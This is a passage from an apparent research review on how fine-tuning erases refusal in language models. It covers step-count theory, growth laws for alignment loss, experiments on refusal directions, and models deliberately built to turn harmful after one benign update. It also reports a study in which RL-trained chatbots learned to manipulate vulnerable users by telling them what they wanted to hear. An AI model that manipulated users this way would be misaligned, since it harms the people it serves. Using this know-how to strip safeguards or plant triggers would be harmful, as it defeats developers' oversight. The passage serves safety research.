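Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, even with perfect optimisation. Within the theory, this is true if the early tokens fully determine whether the response is harmful and positions are independent. If later tokens can still affect harm, the optimum under the standard objective also changes those tokens. Before the horizon, Young's solution multiplies each token's base probability by exp(−λhₜ). In the three-token example with λ = 5, harmful detail after an answer opening gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.0067 = 0.006,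 and turning back gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The probability of detail falls from 90% to about 6%, so the optimal model would usually turn back at the second token. Training may stop well short of this optimum because the model rarely reaches that position.

Shallow alignment is thus the default under common objectives but not an unavoidable property of language models. To train later positions directly, Young proposes a *recovery penalty*. It presents the model with harmful beginnings and penalises it for giving low probability to words that could start a refusal, such as "Sorry":

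penalty = μ × Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ × [1 − P(recovery word | harmful beginning of t − 1 tokens)].

Here μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, can make it weaker at later positions. Every position now has a gradient as long as the model's choice of a recovery word is uncertain, whether or not harm is already settled. Beyond the harm horizon, and if each position can adjust freely, the best solution is simple:

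log-odds of recovery = base model's log-odds + μγᵗ⁻¹.

If the base model would turn back with a probability of 1%, its log-odds are −4.6. With μ = 6 and γ = 1, they rise to 1.4, or a probability of 80%. With γ = 0.95, the penalty at position 30 adds only 1.36, and the probability rises to just under 4%. A strong penalty also moves the model far from its base. The change from 1% to 80% is a KL divergence of 3.2 at that position, compared with about 1.8 at the opening of an ordinary Llama 3.1 reply. Young suggests that such changes could make the model lose some fluency or knowledge.

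The penalty has less effect if the base model almost never recovers after a harmful opening. Raising the probability of recovery from one in a million to 50% would take an increase of 13.8 in the log-odds. A recovery word also does not guarantee a refusal. Young reports no experiments with the penalty, but gives a theoretical reason why training on examples of recovery makes models more resistant to harmful openings.

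Young leaves open whether a transformer can learn to recover from every kind of harmful beginning. Zhang and colleagues' results are encouraging, because their models could still distinguish harmful from harmless conversations hundreds of tokens into an answer. Recovery training may therefore only need to teach the model to use this information when it predicts the next token.

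## What theory predicts about the number of steps needed to erase refusal

A small edit to a model's weights can have the same effect as directional ablation, so a model that refuses is close in weight space to one that mostly doesn't. Pruning experiments also suggest this. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, cite earlier work in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights made its safety collapse, while changing a random 3% had little effect.

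An edit that removes refusal shows that a short path to erasing it exists, but not that fine-tuning will erase it in a few steps. Researchers found that path by looking for it, for instance by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss on the training examples, which need not be the shortest way to stop refusals.

### Short paths and step counts

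Let *a* be the gradient of the refusal margin m, which describes how m changes as each weight changes. If m changed in exact proportion to the weights, the shortest path to a margin of zero would have length m/‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of *a*. A training step moves the weights by −η·g, where η is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient of the training loss. To a first approximation, it changes the margin by

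−η × (a·g).

The length of the path depends only on *a*, while the number of steps also depends on the angle between *a* and *g*. Suppose the margin is 4.6, which corresponds to refusing 99% of the time, and ‖*a*‖ is 10. The path is then 0.46 long. Let the learning rate be 0.01 and ‖*g*‖ also be 10. If *g* points along *a*, each step lowers the margin by 1, and five steps are enough. If the cosine similarity between the two is 0.01, each step lowers the margin by 0.01, and it takes 460 steps. If they are perpendicular, the margin doesn't change.

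The step count therefore depends on the training data. Training on harmful answers directly counteracts refusal, so the gradient should have a large component along *a*. It is much less obvious that the gradient from mathematics problems or summaries has any such component.

### A model with two outcomes

The earlier toy model, which can only refuse or give a harmful answer, also illustrates how the number of steps depends on the starting margin when every training example is a harmful answer. It does not describe any real run.

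The slope of the SFT loss with respect to m is the probability of refusing, p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). One step therefore lowers m by k·p, where k is a constant that sets how strongly a step acts on the margin. Treating the steps as a continuous process gives

dm/dt = −k·p, so m − e^(−m) falls by k per step.

While the model nearly always refuses, e^(−m) is close to zero and the margin itself falls by almost exactly k per step.

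A model that answers 1% of the time has a margin of ln 99 = 4.60, which makes m − e^(−m) equal to 4.59. At even odds the margin is 0 and the expression equals −1, a difference of 5.59, so reaching 50% takes about 5.6/k steps. A model that answers only 0.01% of the time starts with a margin of 9.21 and needs about 10.2/k steps. It is a hundred times less likely to answer but needs less than twice as many steps. Each further tenfold cut in the chance of an answer adds only about 2.3/k steps, so making a model refuse more reliably at the first token should give it little extra protection against SFT on harmful answers.

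Most of this decline would not show in the replies. Under the 60% sampling rule that Qi and colleagues used, the model that starts with a 1% chance of answering would refuse every time for the first 4.8/k steps. Over the next 1.6/k steps, it would go from always refusing to never refusing. After that, its probabilities change more slowly because the loss flattens as the answer becomes likely. Raising the chance of answering from 50% to 90% takes about 10/k steps, longer than raising it from 1% to 50%.

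The model does not specify k. For plain gradient descent on one example, k is the learning rate times ‖a‖². In the earlier numerical example, k is 1 and refusal reaches even odds after about six steps. With k = 0.05, reaching even odds takes 112 steps. AdamW rescales gradients, so the margin would fall by a roughly constant amount per step, and the number of steps would still grow linearly with the margin.

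The two findings about refusal matter mainly because they affect k and how far the effect of training spreads to other requests. Training on one request changes the margin on another in proportion to a·a′, where a′ is the gradient of the other margin. If many harmful requests depend on the same refusal direction, a change that weakens the model's response to that direction lowers all their margins. A few examples could then erase refusal on requests that aren't in the training data. This is a plausible consequence of the single-direction result, but the ablation experiments don't measure these gradients.

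Shallow alignment's contribution to the prediction is less clear. A deeply aligned model might have a separate refusal margin at each of the first 50 positions of a harmful answer, but SFT on the whole answer would push down all 50 at once. If the positions had separate weights, the number of steps would depend mostly on the largest margin, not on the sum of all 50, so depth alone would add few steps. Shallow alignment explains why changing the opening is enough to get a harmful answer, but it doesn't by itself imply that a deeper model would take many more steps to change.

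### On-policy training

On-policy reinforcement learning can reward a harmful answer only after the model has written one. If an answer earns 1 and a refusal earns 0, plain policy gradient lowers the margin by k·p(1 − p) per step instead of k·p. The quantity that falls by k per step is then 2m + e^m − e^(−m), which grows exponentially with the margin. A common variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to each prompt and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this changes the rate to √(p(1 − p)) for large groups, which weakens the contrast with SFT. The gain is smaller for small groups. With eight samples per prompt, a model that answers 1% of the time refuses in all eight 92% of the time, and a group whose replies all earn the same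 reward produces no update. The constant k differs between methods, so the figures below can be compared along a row but not down a column.

| Training method | Steps to 50% from 1% answers | Steps to 50% from 0.01% answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on harmful answers | 5.6/k | 10.2/k |
| Plain policy gradient | 108/k | 10,000/k |
| Policy gradient with normalised rewards, large groups | 20/k | 200/k |

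More general theory agrees with the exponential case. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove for a simplified language model that the number of rewarded samples needed grows as 1/α, where α is the initial probability of the wanted reply. Their bound for training on written examples has no such factor. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) likewise proves that once one outcome has probability p, the policy gradient is at most a constant times 1 − p. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) provides some experimental support. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models in three simulated settings where a chatbot could earn reward by telling vulnerable users what they wanted to hear. In a therapy setting, larger chat models mostly resisted, but two 7B base models became about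 as exploitative as the smallest chat models. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training, not size, protects a model, because the model rarely produces the behaviour that RL would reinforce. However, larger models behaved worse in the other two settings, and the study did not include SFT runs or measure refusal of harmful requests.

### Quadratic and quartic laws

The two-outcome model doesn't cover fine-tuning on data with no harmful content, which is the case that concerns most developers. Springer and colleagues try to explain why this can also damage safety and how the damage should grow with training time.

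They define the loss of alignment as the drop in the average log-probability that a model gives to a reference set of good replies, such as refusals. They assume that the aligned model already matches the reference distribution exactly. The loss then equals the KL divergence of the original model from the fine-tuned one on those requests. The divergence is zero before fine-tuning starts and can't be negative, so it has no slope there. For a small change in weights Δ, it is approximately

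loss ≈ ½ × ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the *Fisher information*, a matrix that states how strongly a small weight change in each direction alters the model's output distribution.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and their sensitivities in F are 100 and 0.01. Moving the first weight by 0.1 has an effect of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Moving the second by the same amount has an effect of 0.00005. Springer and colleagues assume that real models are similar, with a few very sensitive directions and many that hardly matter. They call the span of the most sensitive directions the *alignment sensitivity subspace*.

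A random change to the weights would barely move them within this subspace. On average, a random direction in n dimensions has d/n of its squared length in any given d-dimensional subspace. With ten sensitive directions and a billion weights, that share is one hundred-millionth. But training updates are not random, and Springer and colleagues distinguish two ways they can reach the subspace.

In the *first-order regime*, the fine-tuning gradient has a component c in the subspace from the start, so the weights move about c·t along it in training time t (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps). The loss depends on the square of this distance, so it grows as t². Training on harmful answers should fall into this regime. The two-outcome model also does, since its KL divergence initially grows with the square of the number of steps.

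In the *second-order regime*, the gradient is almost perpendicular to the subspace at first. But it changes as the weights change, and it can turn towards the subspace. Take a safety-sensitive weight u and a task weight w, both starting at zero, and a fine-tuning loss of

L = −w − 0.1 × u × w.

At the start, changing u has no effect on L, so training changes only w. After time t, w has grown to about t, and the slope of L with respect to u is −0.1t. Increasing u now lowers L, so training pushes u up at a growing rate, and u reaches about 0.05t². If u has a sensitivity of 100, the loss of alignment is ½ × 100 × (0.05t²)² = 0.125t⁴.

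Springer and colleagues call this effect *curvature coupling* and derive a fourth-power law from it. At a constant learning rate and batch size, doubling either the number of training examples or the number of epochs doubles t. The loss should then grow by a factor of 4 in the first-order regime and 16 in the second-order regime. In the table, both laws start from the same loss at ten steps.

| Steps | Loss if it grows as t² | Loss if it grows as t⁴ |
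|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 40 | 0.016 | 0.256 |

A fourth-power curve stays close to zero for a while and then rises steeply, so a smooth change could look like a sudden collapse. The two-outcome model can produce the same appearance, because the margin falls steadily but the replies change only near even odds. A sudden drop in refusals therefore doesn't show that curvature coupling caused it.

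The fourth-power law has weaknesses as a forecast. The proof's lower bound on the loss subtracts an error term that can grow as t³. Because t³ is larger than t⁴ for small t, the bound does not guarantee fourth-power growth at the very start of training. The proof also assumes that curvature coupling is present, so the theorem implies nothing about a dataset for which the coupling is zero. The decline that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only when their conditions hold.

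Both laws also describe small changes, and erasing refusal is a large one. In the two-outcome model, going from 99% refusal to 50% produces a KL divergence of 0.64, but the quadratic approximation gives only 0.10. The approximation is too low because it holds the sensitivity of the output to the margin, p(1 − p), at its starting value of 0.01, although it rises to 0.25 along the way. Even with the correct exponent, we could therefore predict only how the damage begins, not how many steps it takes to erase refusal.

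### The overlap experiment

Springer and colleagues tested whether sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions and whether movement in those directions predicts harm. They computed gradients on 100 safe replies, compressed them to 4,096 dimensions by random projection, and estimated F separately for each weight matrix. The eigenvalues, which measure sensitivity along F's main directions, fell off sharply. Part of this result comes from the method, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The steep decline among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions.

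They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. For each weight matrix, they took the total change ΔW, compressed it in the same way to a vector v, and computed an *overlap score*:

overlap = vᵀFv.

This is twice the loss that the quadratic approximation predicts for that matrix. They trained each model once by updating all its weights and once with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They then compared the scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful the fine-tuned models' replies to 520 harmful requests were.

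| Fine-tuning data | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| 100 random instructions | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| 100 instructions chosen to damage safety | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
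| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| 100 harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

When training updated all the weights, the bad advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the openly harmful answers, and the benign datasets scored much lower. The chosen instructions were an exception, because they did a lot of damage but their overlap did not clearly separate them from the benign data. Overlap also distinguishes categories of data better than amounts of harm. In Qwen, the mathematics problems count as benign but raised harmfulness to 3.42, not far below risky financial advice at 3.78.

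With LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harmfulness in either model. This matters in practice because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune large models. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, so that sensitivities measured in the original model no longer apply, or that curvature matters more with LoRA, but they did not test either explanation. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 before LoRA fine-tuning and 1.10 after it on two of the benign datasets, which contradicts their statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

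The overlap score also can't predict how many steps are safe, because computing it requires the weight change from a finished training run. Someone could still use it as a warning of damage before testing the model's replies.

The experiment does not test the fourth-power law, because Springer and colleagues rated each model before and after training and did not plot the loss of alignment against training time. They also say the curvature term would take too much computation to calculate. A fairly simple direct test would be to save a model after 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps of training on unrelated data, measure the KL divergence on refusals each time, and check whether each doubling of the steps multiplies it by about 4 or about 16.

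### Whether safety has its own subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about the geometry. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, they looked for a set of weight directions that affects safety without affecting usefulness, and found none in five Llama and Qwen models.

They built candidate subspaces from the directions in each weight matrix that account for most of the difference between a base model and its aligned version. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace. Compared with random subspaces, the candidate subspaces preserved more of both the improvement in mathematics and the increase in harmfulness. Any training seems to have a large effect along these directions.

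In another experiment, 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Removing directions from the update reduced the gain in mathematics and the rise in harmfulness together. If harm had its own directions, removing them should have made the model safer without losing the gain in mathematics. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the update in the top 75% of directions, Qwen-2.5 3B retained 58% of its gain in accuracy and 56% of its rise in harmfulness.

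They also compared the main directions of different updates. In the aligned models, the strongest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and mathematics, although one might expect harmful fine-tuning and safety training to use the same directions because they have opposite effects on the same behaviour.

These results do not refute Springer and colleagues, because the two groups define their subspaces differently. Springer and colleagues' theory requires directions to which refusals are highly sensitive, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether such directions affect *only* safety. A direction can strongly affect both refusals and mathematics, and the quadratic and quartic laws would still apply.

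The overlap, however, weakens the case for the fourth-power law, which requires the gradient of an unrelated task to start out almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions. If safety and general learning share their most effective directions, an ordinary task's gradient may have a component along them from the first step. The damage would then grow as t², even without curvature. Springer and colleagues did not report how close to perpendicular the gradients of their benign datasets were, so it is unclear whether the damage from those datasets grows as t² or t⁴.

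Ponkshe and colleagues extend their conclusion to activations, where it seems to conflict with the discovery of a refusal direction. They compared the directions in which activations vary most and found that harmful and useful prompts share many of them. This comparison can easily miss a single direction, because two sets of activations can vary in nearly the same ways and still have different averages. Arditi and colleagues used the difference between averages to find the refusal direction. They also took it from the template tokens before the reply, while Ponkshe and colleagues used activations from the last token that the model generated.

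### Identical behaviour, different step counts

All these calculations contain a quantity that describes how sensitive refusal is to the weights (k in the two-outcome model, F and the curvature coupling in the geometric one). Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that this sensitivity cannot, in general, be estimated from behaviour. For example, we can't assume that a model that refuses more reliably will take longer to change.

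A network with two weights, whose output is w₂ × w₁ × x, illustrates the idea behind the proof. The output is x when both weights are 1, and also when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two networks. But their gradients differ. A small training step changes the output by an amount proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second, so the same step changes the second network's output about 50 times as much. If the output were a refusal margin, the two networks would refuse equally often, but their values of k would differ by a factor of about 50.

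In a larger network, Bakman and colleagues insert an invertible matrix and its inverse side by side between two layers. The two cancel, so the network's function stays the same, but the choice of matrix controls what the next gradient step will do. They prove that one step on any dataset, even a harmless one, can then make the network produce a chosen forbidden output. They state in a short summary of the work that with a hidden layer of width h, a single step can do this for up to h − 1 chosen outputs at once.

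To check that something similar can happen in language models, they trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave safely before a simulated update on harmless data but harmfully after it. This single update used 32 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table shows the average safety score of Llama's replies to the harmful requests in AdvBench, where 1 means a classifier judged every reply safe.

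| | Ordinary Llama | Specially trained Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| After one step on the same Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| After one step on other Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.094 |
| After one step on Dolly, another instruction dataset | 0.987 | 0.223 |
| After one step on GSM8K mathematics problems | 0.975 | 0.923 |

Before the update, the two versions were almost equally safe. Afterwards, the special version answered most of the harmful requests, while the other had barely changed. Updating on similar data also caused damage, but updating on mathematics problems caused little of it. The result for mathematics problems depends on the size of the step. When the special version was trained and updated with a learning rate ten times as high, one step on those problems also led to severely harmful replies. With a learning rate ten times lower, the training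 failed. The special version was already unsafe about half the time before the update, and the update made no further difference.

Bakman and colleagues built these models deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training produces anything so fragile. Their unmodified models stayed safe after a single harmless step in nearly every test. The specially trained models' outputs were also only similar to those of the originals, not identical as in the proof, so a more thorough test might have told the models apart.

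But even for ordinary models, the theorem rules out predicting the number of steps from behaviour alone. Two models with the same refusal rate, or even the same refusal margin on every request, can need very different numbers of steps to erase refusal. Researchers have to measure how the margin responds to changes in the weights, or run the training and count the steps.

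## Fine-tuning runs in which the loss of refusal was tracked step by step

Most fine-tuning studies test a model only before and after training, which shows whether refusal disappeared but not when. Qi and colleagues also tested their model during training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs in batches of 64 and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on the 330 HEx-PHI requests. The ASR rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

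The full run of 25 epochs ended at an average of 88.9% over three repetitions, so nearly all the loss of refusal happened in the first six steps. Those six steps went through the data three to six times, depending on how the program handled incomplete batches.

### Loss, gradient and divergence by position

Qi and colleagues broke this run down by output position in three plots. One shows the cross-entropy loss at each position, averaged over the 100 harmful answers. For the original chat model, the loss was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Shallow alignment predicts this, because the chat model gives the opening of a harmful answer a low probability but predicts the rest much as a base model would.

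Another plot shows the size of the gradient from each token position's loss, which indicates how strongly that position affects the weight update. The gradients were again much larger for the first few tokens.

For the third plot, the fine-tuned model wrote a reply y to each HEx-PHI request x, and Qi and colleagues compared its predictions with those of the original chat model at every position t:

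KL( fine-tuned(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ original(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ).

After a few steps, the fine-tuned model differed greatly from the original at the first tokens and much less at later ones. Fine-tuning therefore mostly affected the same tokens that safety training had, and Qi and colleagues give this as the reason so few steps were enough to remove refusal.

The plots do not establish that the opening tokens alone caused the loss of refusal. They show the size of the gradient at each position but not its direction, and a harmful answer has many more late tokens than early ones, so the late gradients could add up. The divergence plot also compares different kinds of text at different steps. After two steps, most of the model's replies were still not harmful, so the later positions on the two-step curve presumably come largely from refusals. After six steps, they come mostly from harmful answers.

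### Fitting the two-outcome model

The two-outcome model did not give a value for the constant k, which sets how strongly a step acts on the refusal margin m, but we can estimate it from Qi and colleagues' run. If we treat the attack success rate as the probability of answering, the initial 1.5% corresponds to a margin of ln(98.5/1.5) = 4.18, and the 22.4% after two steps corresponds to 1.24. In the model, m − e^(−m) falls by k per step. It fell from 4.17 to 0.95 over those two steps, so k was about 1.6.

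| Steps | Measured ASR | Log-odds of refusal | k over the last two steps | ASR if k were always 2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 4.18 | | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 1.24 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 4 | 76.4% | −1.17 | 2.7 | 78% |
| 6 | 87.9% | −1.98 | 2.4 | 88% |

The three estimates of k agree within a factor of two. The last column uses the single value that matches the first and last measurements. It comes close after four steps but predicts nearly twice the measured ASR after two, so the real model lost refusal more slowly at first. The fit can't explain why refusal disappeared in a handful of steps rather than hundreds, because the value of k came from the same run.

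The last estimate is the least reliable. The full run ended at 88.9% under Qi and colleagues' strict judge, which may be close to the highest score the test can give. If 88.9% is the ceiling, the model had reached 99% of it after six steps. Rescaling the figures to that ceiling leaves the first estimate at 1.6 but raises the second to 4.3 and the third to about 42.

A more basic problem is that the ASR is a share of requests, while the simpler model describes the probability of answering one request. Suppose instead that the language model answers a request whenever the request's margin is below zero, and that margins are normally distributed across requests. An ASR of 1.5% then puts the average margin 2.17 standard deviations above zero. After two, four and six steps, the average is at 0.76, −0.72 and −1.17. It would then have fallen at an almost constant rate of 0.7 standard deviations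 per step for four steps, and more slowly after that. Four measurements can't distinguish this account from the simpler model. That would require recording every request's margin at every step.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on models that write code, comes closer to measuring the margin itself by estimating the probability that a reply begins with one of 22 refusal openings. In five models, harmful fine-tuning reduced this probability from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. In log-odds, the fall is between 2.7 and 5.9, compared with 6.2 in Qi and colleagues' run. Fine-tuning had changed the openings of the replies as well as their judged content, as the theory requires.

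### Training data without harmful content

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal when none of the training examples is harmful. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the harmless examples that weaken refusal most by comparing their gradients and internal representations with those of harmful examples. According to Springer and colleagues' summary, refusals dropped sharply within five gradient steps, and 100 harmless examples were enough to weaken refusal.

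Qi and colleagues observed a similarly early drop in refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two ordinary tasks, writing database queries and summarising dialogues. After ten steps, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 13.6% for queries and 22.1% for summaries. More than 600 steps later, the rates were only slightly higher, at 14.9% and 25.5%.

The harmless runs used the same model, learning rate, batch size and judge as the harmful run, so their speeds can be compared. Ten steps on dialogue summaries raised the ASR about as much as two steps on harmful answers. But the ASR kept rising to nearly 90% in the harmful run, while it levelled off in the harmless ones.

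The quadratic and quartic growth laws do not fit this plateau. Going from 10 to 600 steps at a fixed learning rate would multiply the damage by 3,600 under the quadratic law and by about 13 million under the quartic one. Both laws apply only to small changes, so in these runs they could have held for the first few steps at most.

Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning damages refusal because the training examples open differently from the model's own answers. On harmless requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat almost always begins with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the training examples start directly with the query or the summary. The loss at the first tokens is therefore high, and the resulting large updates may also disturb the openings of refusals. The per-position gradients fit this explanation, as they were again largest at the first few tokens. However, any cause that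 acts mainly through large early updates would produce the same timing. The damage also varies a lot between datasets and models. Training on mathematics problems raised Llama's ASR to only 3.3%, and none of the three harmless datasets raised Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's above 2.9%, though Gemma was trained at a quarter of Llama's learning rate.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset for five epochs with a batch size of 20, which is 25 steps. They started from the standard chat models and from versions that had an ASR of 0% on HEx-PHI after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples.

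| Starting model | Llama, before | Llama, after 25 steps | Qwen, before | Qwen, after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |

In both families, the version with 256 extra examples was safer than the standard model before fine-tuning and less safe after it. Bakman and colleagues had proved that you cannot, in general, tell from a model's behaviour how quickly it will change, and these runs are an example that nobody designed to show this. The 10,000 extra examples made Llama more resistant than its standard version but did not help Qwen.

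The ASR also levelled off in these runs. After training on 5,000 examples, or 1,250 steps, the standard models had an ASR of 71.2% for Llama and 57.9% for Qwen, slightly lower than after 100 examples. A Llama version trained to refuse with DPO reached 67.0% after 100 examples and 67.9% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues did not test the models within the first 25 steps, so refusal may have disappeared well before step 25.

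Guo and colleagues describe the damage as selective, with safety collapsing while other abilities decline only a little. Qwen's results support this, as its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 74.3% to 69.7% over the same 25 steps. Llama's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and after 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The Llama runs therefore damaged much more than refusal, and some of the ASR may reflect a general breakdown of the model.

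They also tested whether the damage requires examples like those He and colleagues had looked for. Using the gradient comparison, they picked the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted *least* with safety. The ASR of the three Llama versions still rose to between 53% and 55%, compared with 63–83% for random examples. With another published selection method, it rose to between 62% and 71%. For the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, the data selected by that method did more damage than random data. Conflicting gradients therefore worsen the damage but are not necessary for it.

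*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless examples do more damage the more often the aligned model refused their prompts before fine-tuning. The exception is when a surface feature of the prompts lets the model fit the examples without becoming less likely to refuse in general.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) followed 40 harmless fine-tuning runs with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). After 200 steps, refusal had weakened in 22 of the models and remained intact in 18. The paper also tested the models after 25, 50 and 100 steps, using classifiers fitted to the aligned model's activations and then frozen. The classifiers' readings changed before harmful compliance rose, so a model that still refuses after 50 steps may already be closer to the point where it stops refusing.

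### Movement of the refusal direction

Fine-tuning might shrink the component that harmful requests produce along the original refusal direction, or it might rotate the direction itself, so that the difference between harmful and harmless activations points somewhere else. An experiment that measures only one of these changes could miss the other.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, measured how the refusal direction rotates during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B with LoRA on 16,659 harmless examples of reasoning problems and general dialogue. At several points during the ten epochs, they recomputed the difference-in-means direction at every layer and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction rotated throughout training in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. The rotation tended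 to grow with depth in the Llama models, while in Qwen it was largest in the middle layers.

The average attack success rate over six tests rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. Four of the six tests use jailbreak prompts, which account for much of the increase. For Llama 2, the average harmfulness rating on plain harmful requests from AdvBench rose only from 1.03 to 2.02 on a scale of 1 to 5, but on one set of jailbreak prompts it rose from 1.01 to 4.29.

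Du and colleagues attribute the sharp early rotation to the high loss at the start of training, which leads to large updates. Their measurements are too coarse to show how the rotation relates to a collapse of refusal within six steps. One epoch on 16,659 examples takes 130 steps even with a batch size of 128, so the direction could have turned in the first ten steps or gradually over the whole epoch. Rotation also does not have to weaken refusal, because later layers can still turn the direction into refusal words if they change along with it.

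Harmful training data also rotates the safety readouts. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports a mean angular deviation of 54.4° after harmful fine-tuning, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.58.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked both kinds of change while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only ten synthetic harmful examples. They first found a refusal cone in the original model, following Wollschläger and colleagues, and wrote the k perpendicular directions that span it as the columns of a matrix B₀. As training went on, they measured:

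- the *projection*, which is the length of the part of a harmful request's activation that lies in the span of the original cone;
- the *alignment*, which is the cosine similarity between the activation and that part;
- the *drift*, for which they recomputed the cone's directions as Bₜ and calculated 1 − ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖/k, where ‖·‖ is the sum of the matrix's singular values;
- the *interference*, which is the share of an update's length that lies in the span of the original cone.

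For a cone with a single direction, drift is one minus the absolute cosine similarity, so a rotation of 60° gives a drift of 0.5. An interference of 0.3 would mean that the component of an activation update along the refusal directions is 30% as long as the whole update. If the cone had five dimensions out of 4,096, a random update would have an interference of only about 0.035.

Projection and alignment fell during training, while drift and interference rose, and all four changes closely tracked the rise in attack success rate (ASR). Harmful requests therefore produced a weaker signal along the original directions, and the directions also moved. The same happened with LoRA and with a method that learns edits to the model's activations without changing its weights.

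All of these changes could result from the same updates, so their close match in timing does not show which one caused the loss of refusal. The interference score is the hardest to interpret because it is computed as if training moved the activation directly down the gradient, although LoRA changes weights. It also has no sign, so an update that strengthened refusal would score as high as one that weakened it.

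After training with LoRA, Llama's attack success rate (ASR) was 69–75% on three benchmarks. The results were similar for Gemma-2-9B (68–74%), Gemma-2-2B (71–78%) and Qwen2.5-7B (72–79%). Asif and Amiri count every reply that isn't a refusal as a success, so their ASR could include harmless or garbled replies. But 66–69% of Llama's replies also received one of the top harmfulness ratings, so harmless or garbled replies are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

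### A refusal signal that no longer wins

Zhao and colleagues had found that training a model to accept harmful requests leaves its representation of harmfulness largely intact. Guo and colleagues traced the refusal signal between that representation and the first word of the response. They compared the model version trained with 10,000 extra safety examples before and after the 25 fine-tuning steps on Alpaca.

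Their first test used a *logit lens*, which turns the residual stream after each layer into logits, much as Weng and colleagues had done. At the position where the reply begins, Guo and colleagues computed for each layer

margin = highest logit of any refusal token − highest logit of any compliance token.

Before fine-tuning, the refusal logit grew through the late layers and ended above the compliance logit. Afterwards, it still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rose earlier and went higher, so the margin (refusal minus compliance) never became positive. If the logits were 12 for refusal and 9 for compliance before fine-tuning, and 11 and 14 after it, the margin would fall from 3 to −3 even though the refusal logit dropped by only 1.

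Fine-tuning on harmless instructions could plausibly have this effect, because it trains the model to start answering but doesn't specifically train it to suppress refusal words. The effect is different when the training data is harmful. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, the late layers of the original model predicted refusal words, while those of the fine-tuned model predicted affirmative and code-related words.

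The logit lens is only a readout, so Guo and colleagues followed it with activation patching. They ran the two versions on the same request, copied the residual stream at the first reply position after one layer from one version (the donor) into the other (the recipient), and let the recipient finish its computation. They measured

effect = (patched margin − recipient's margin) / (donor's margin − recipient's margin).

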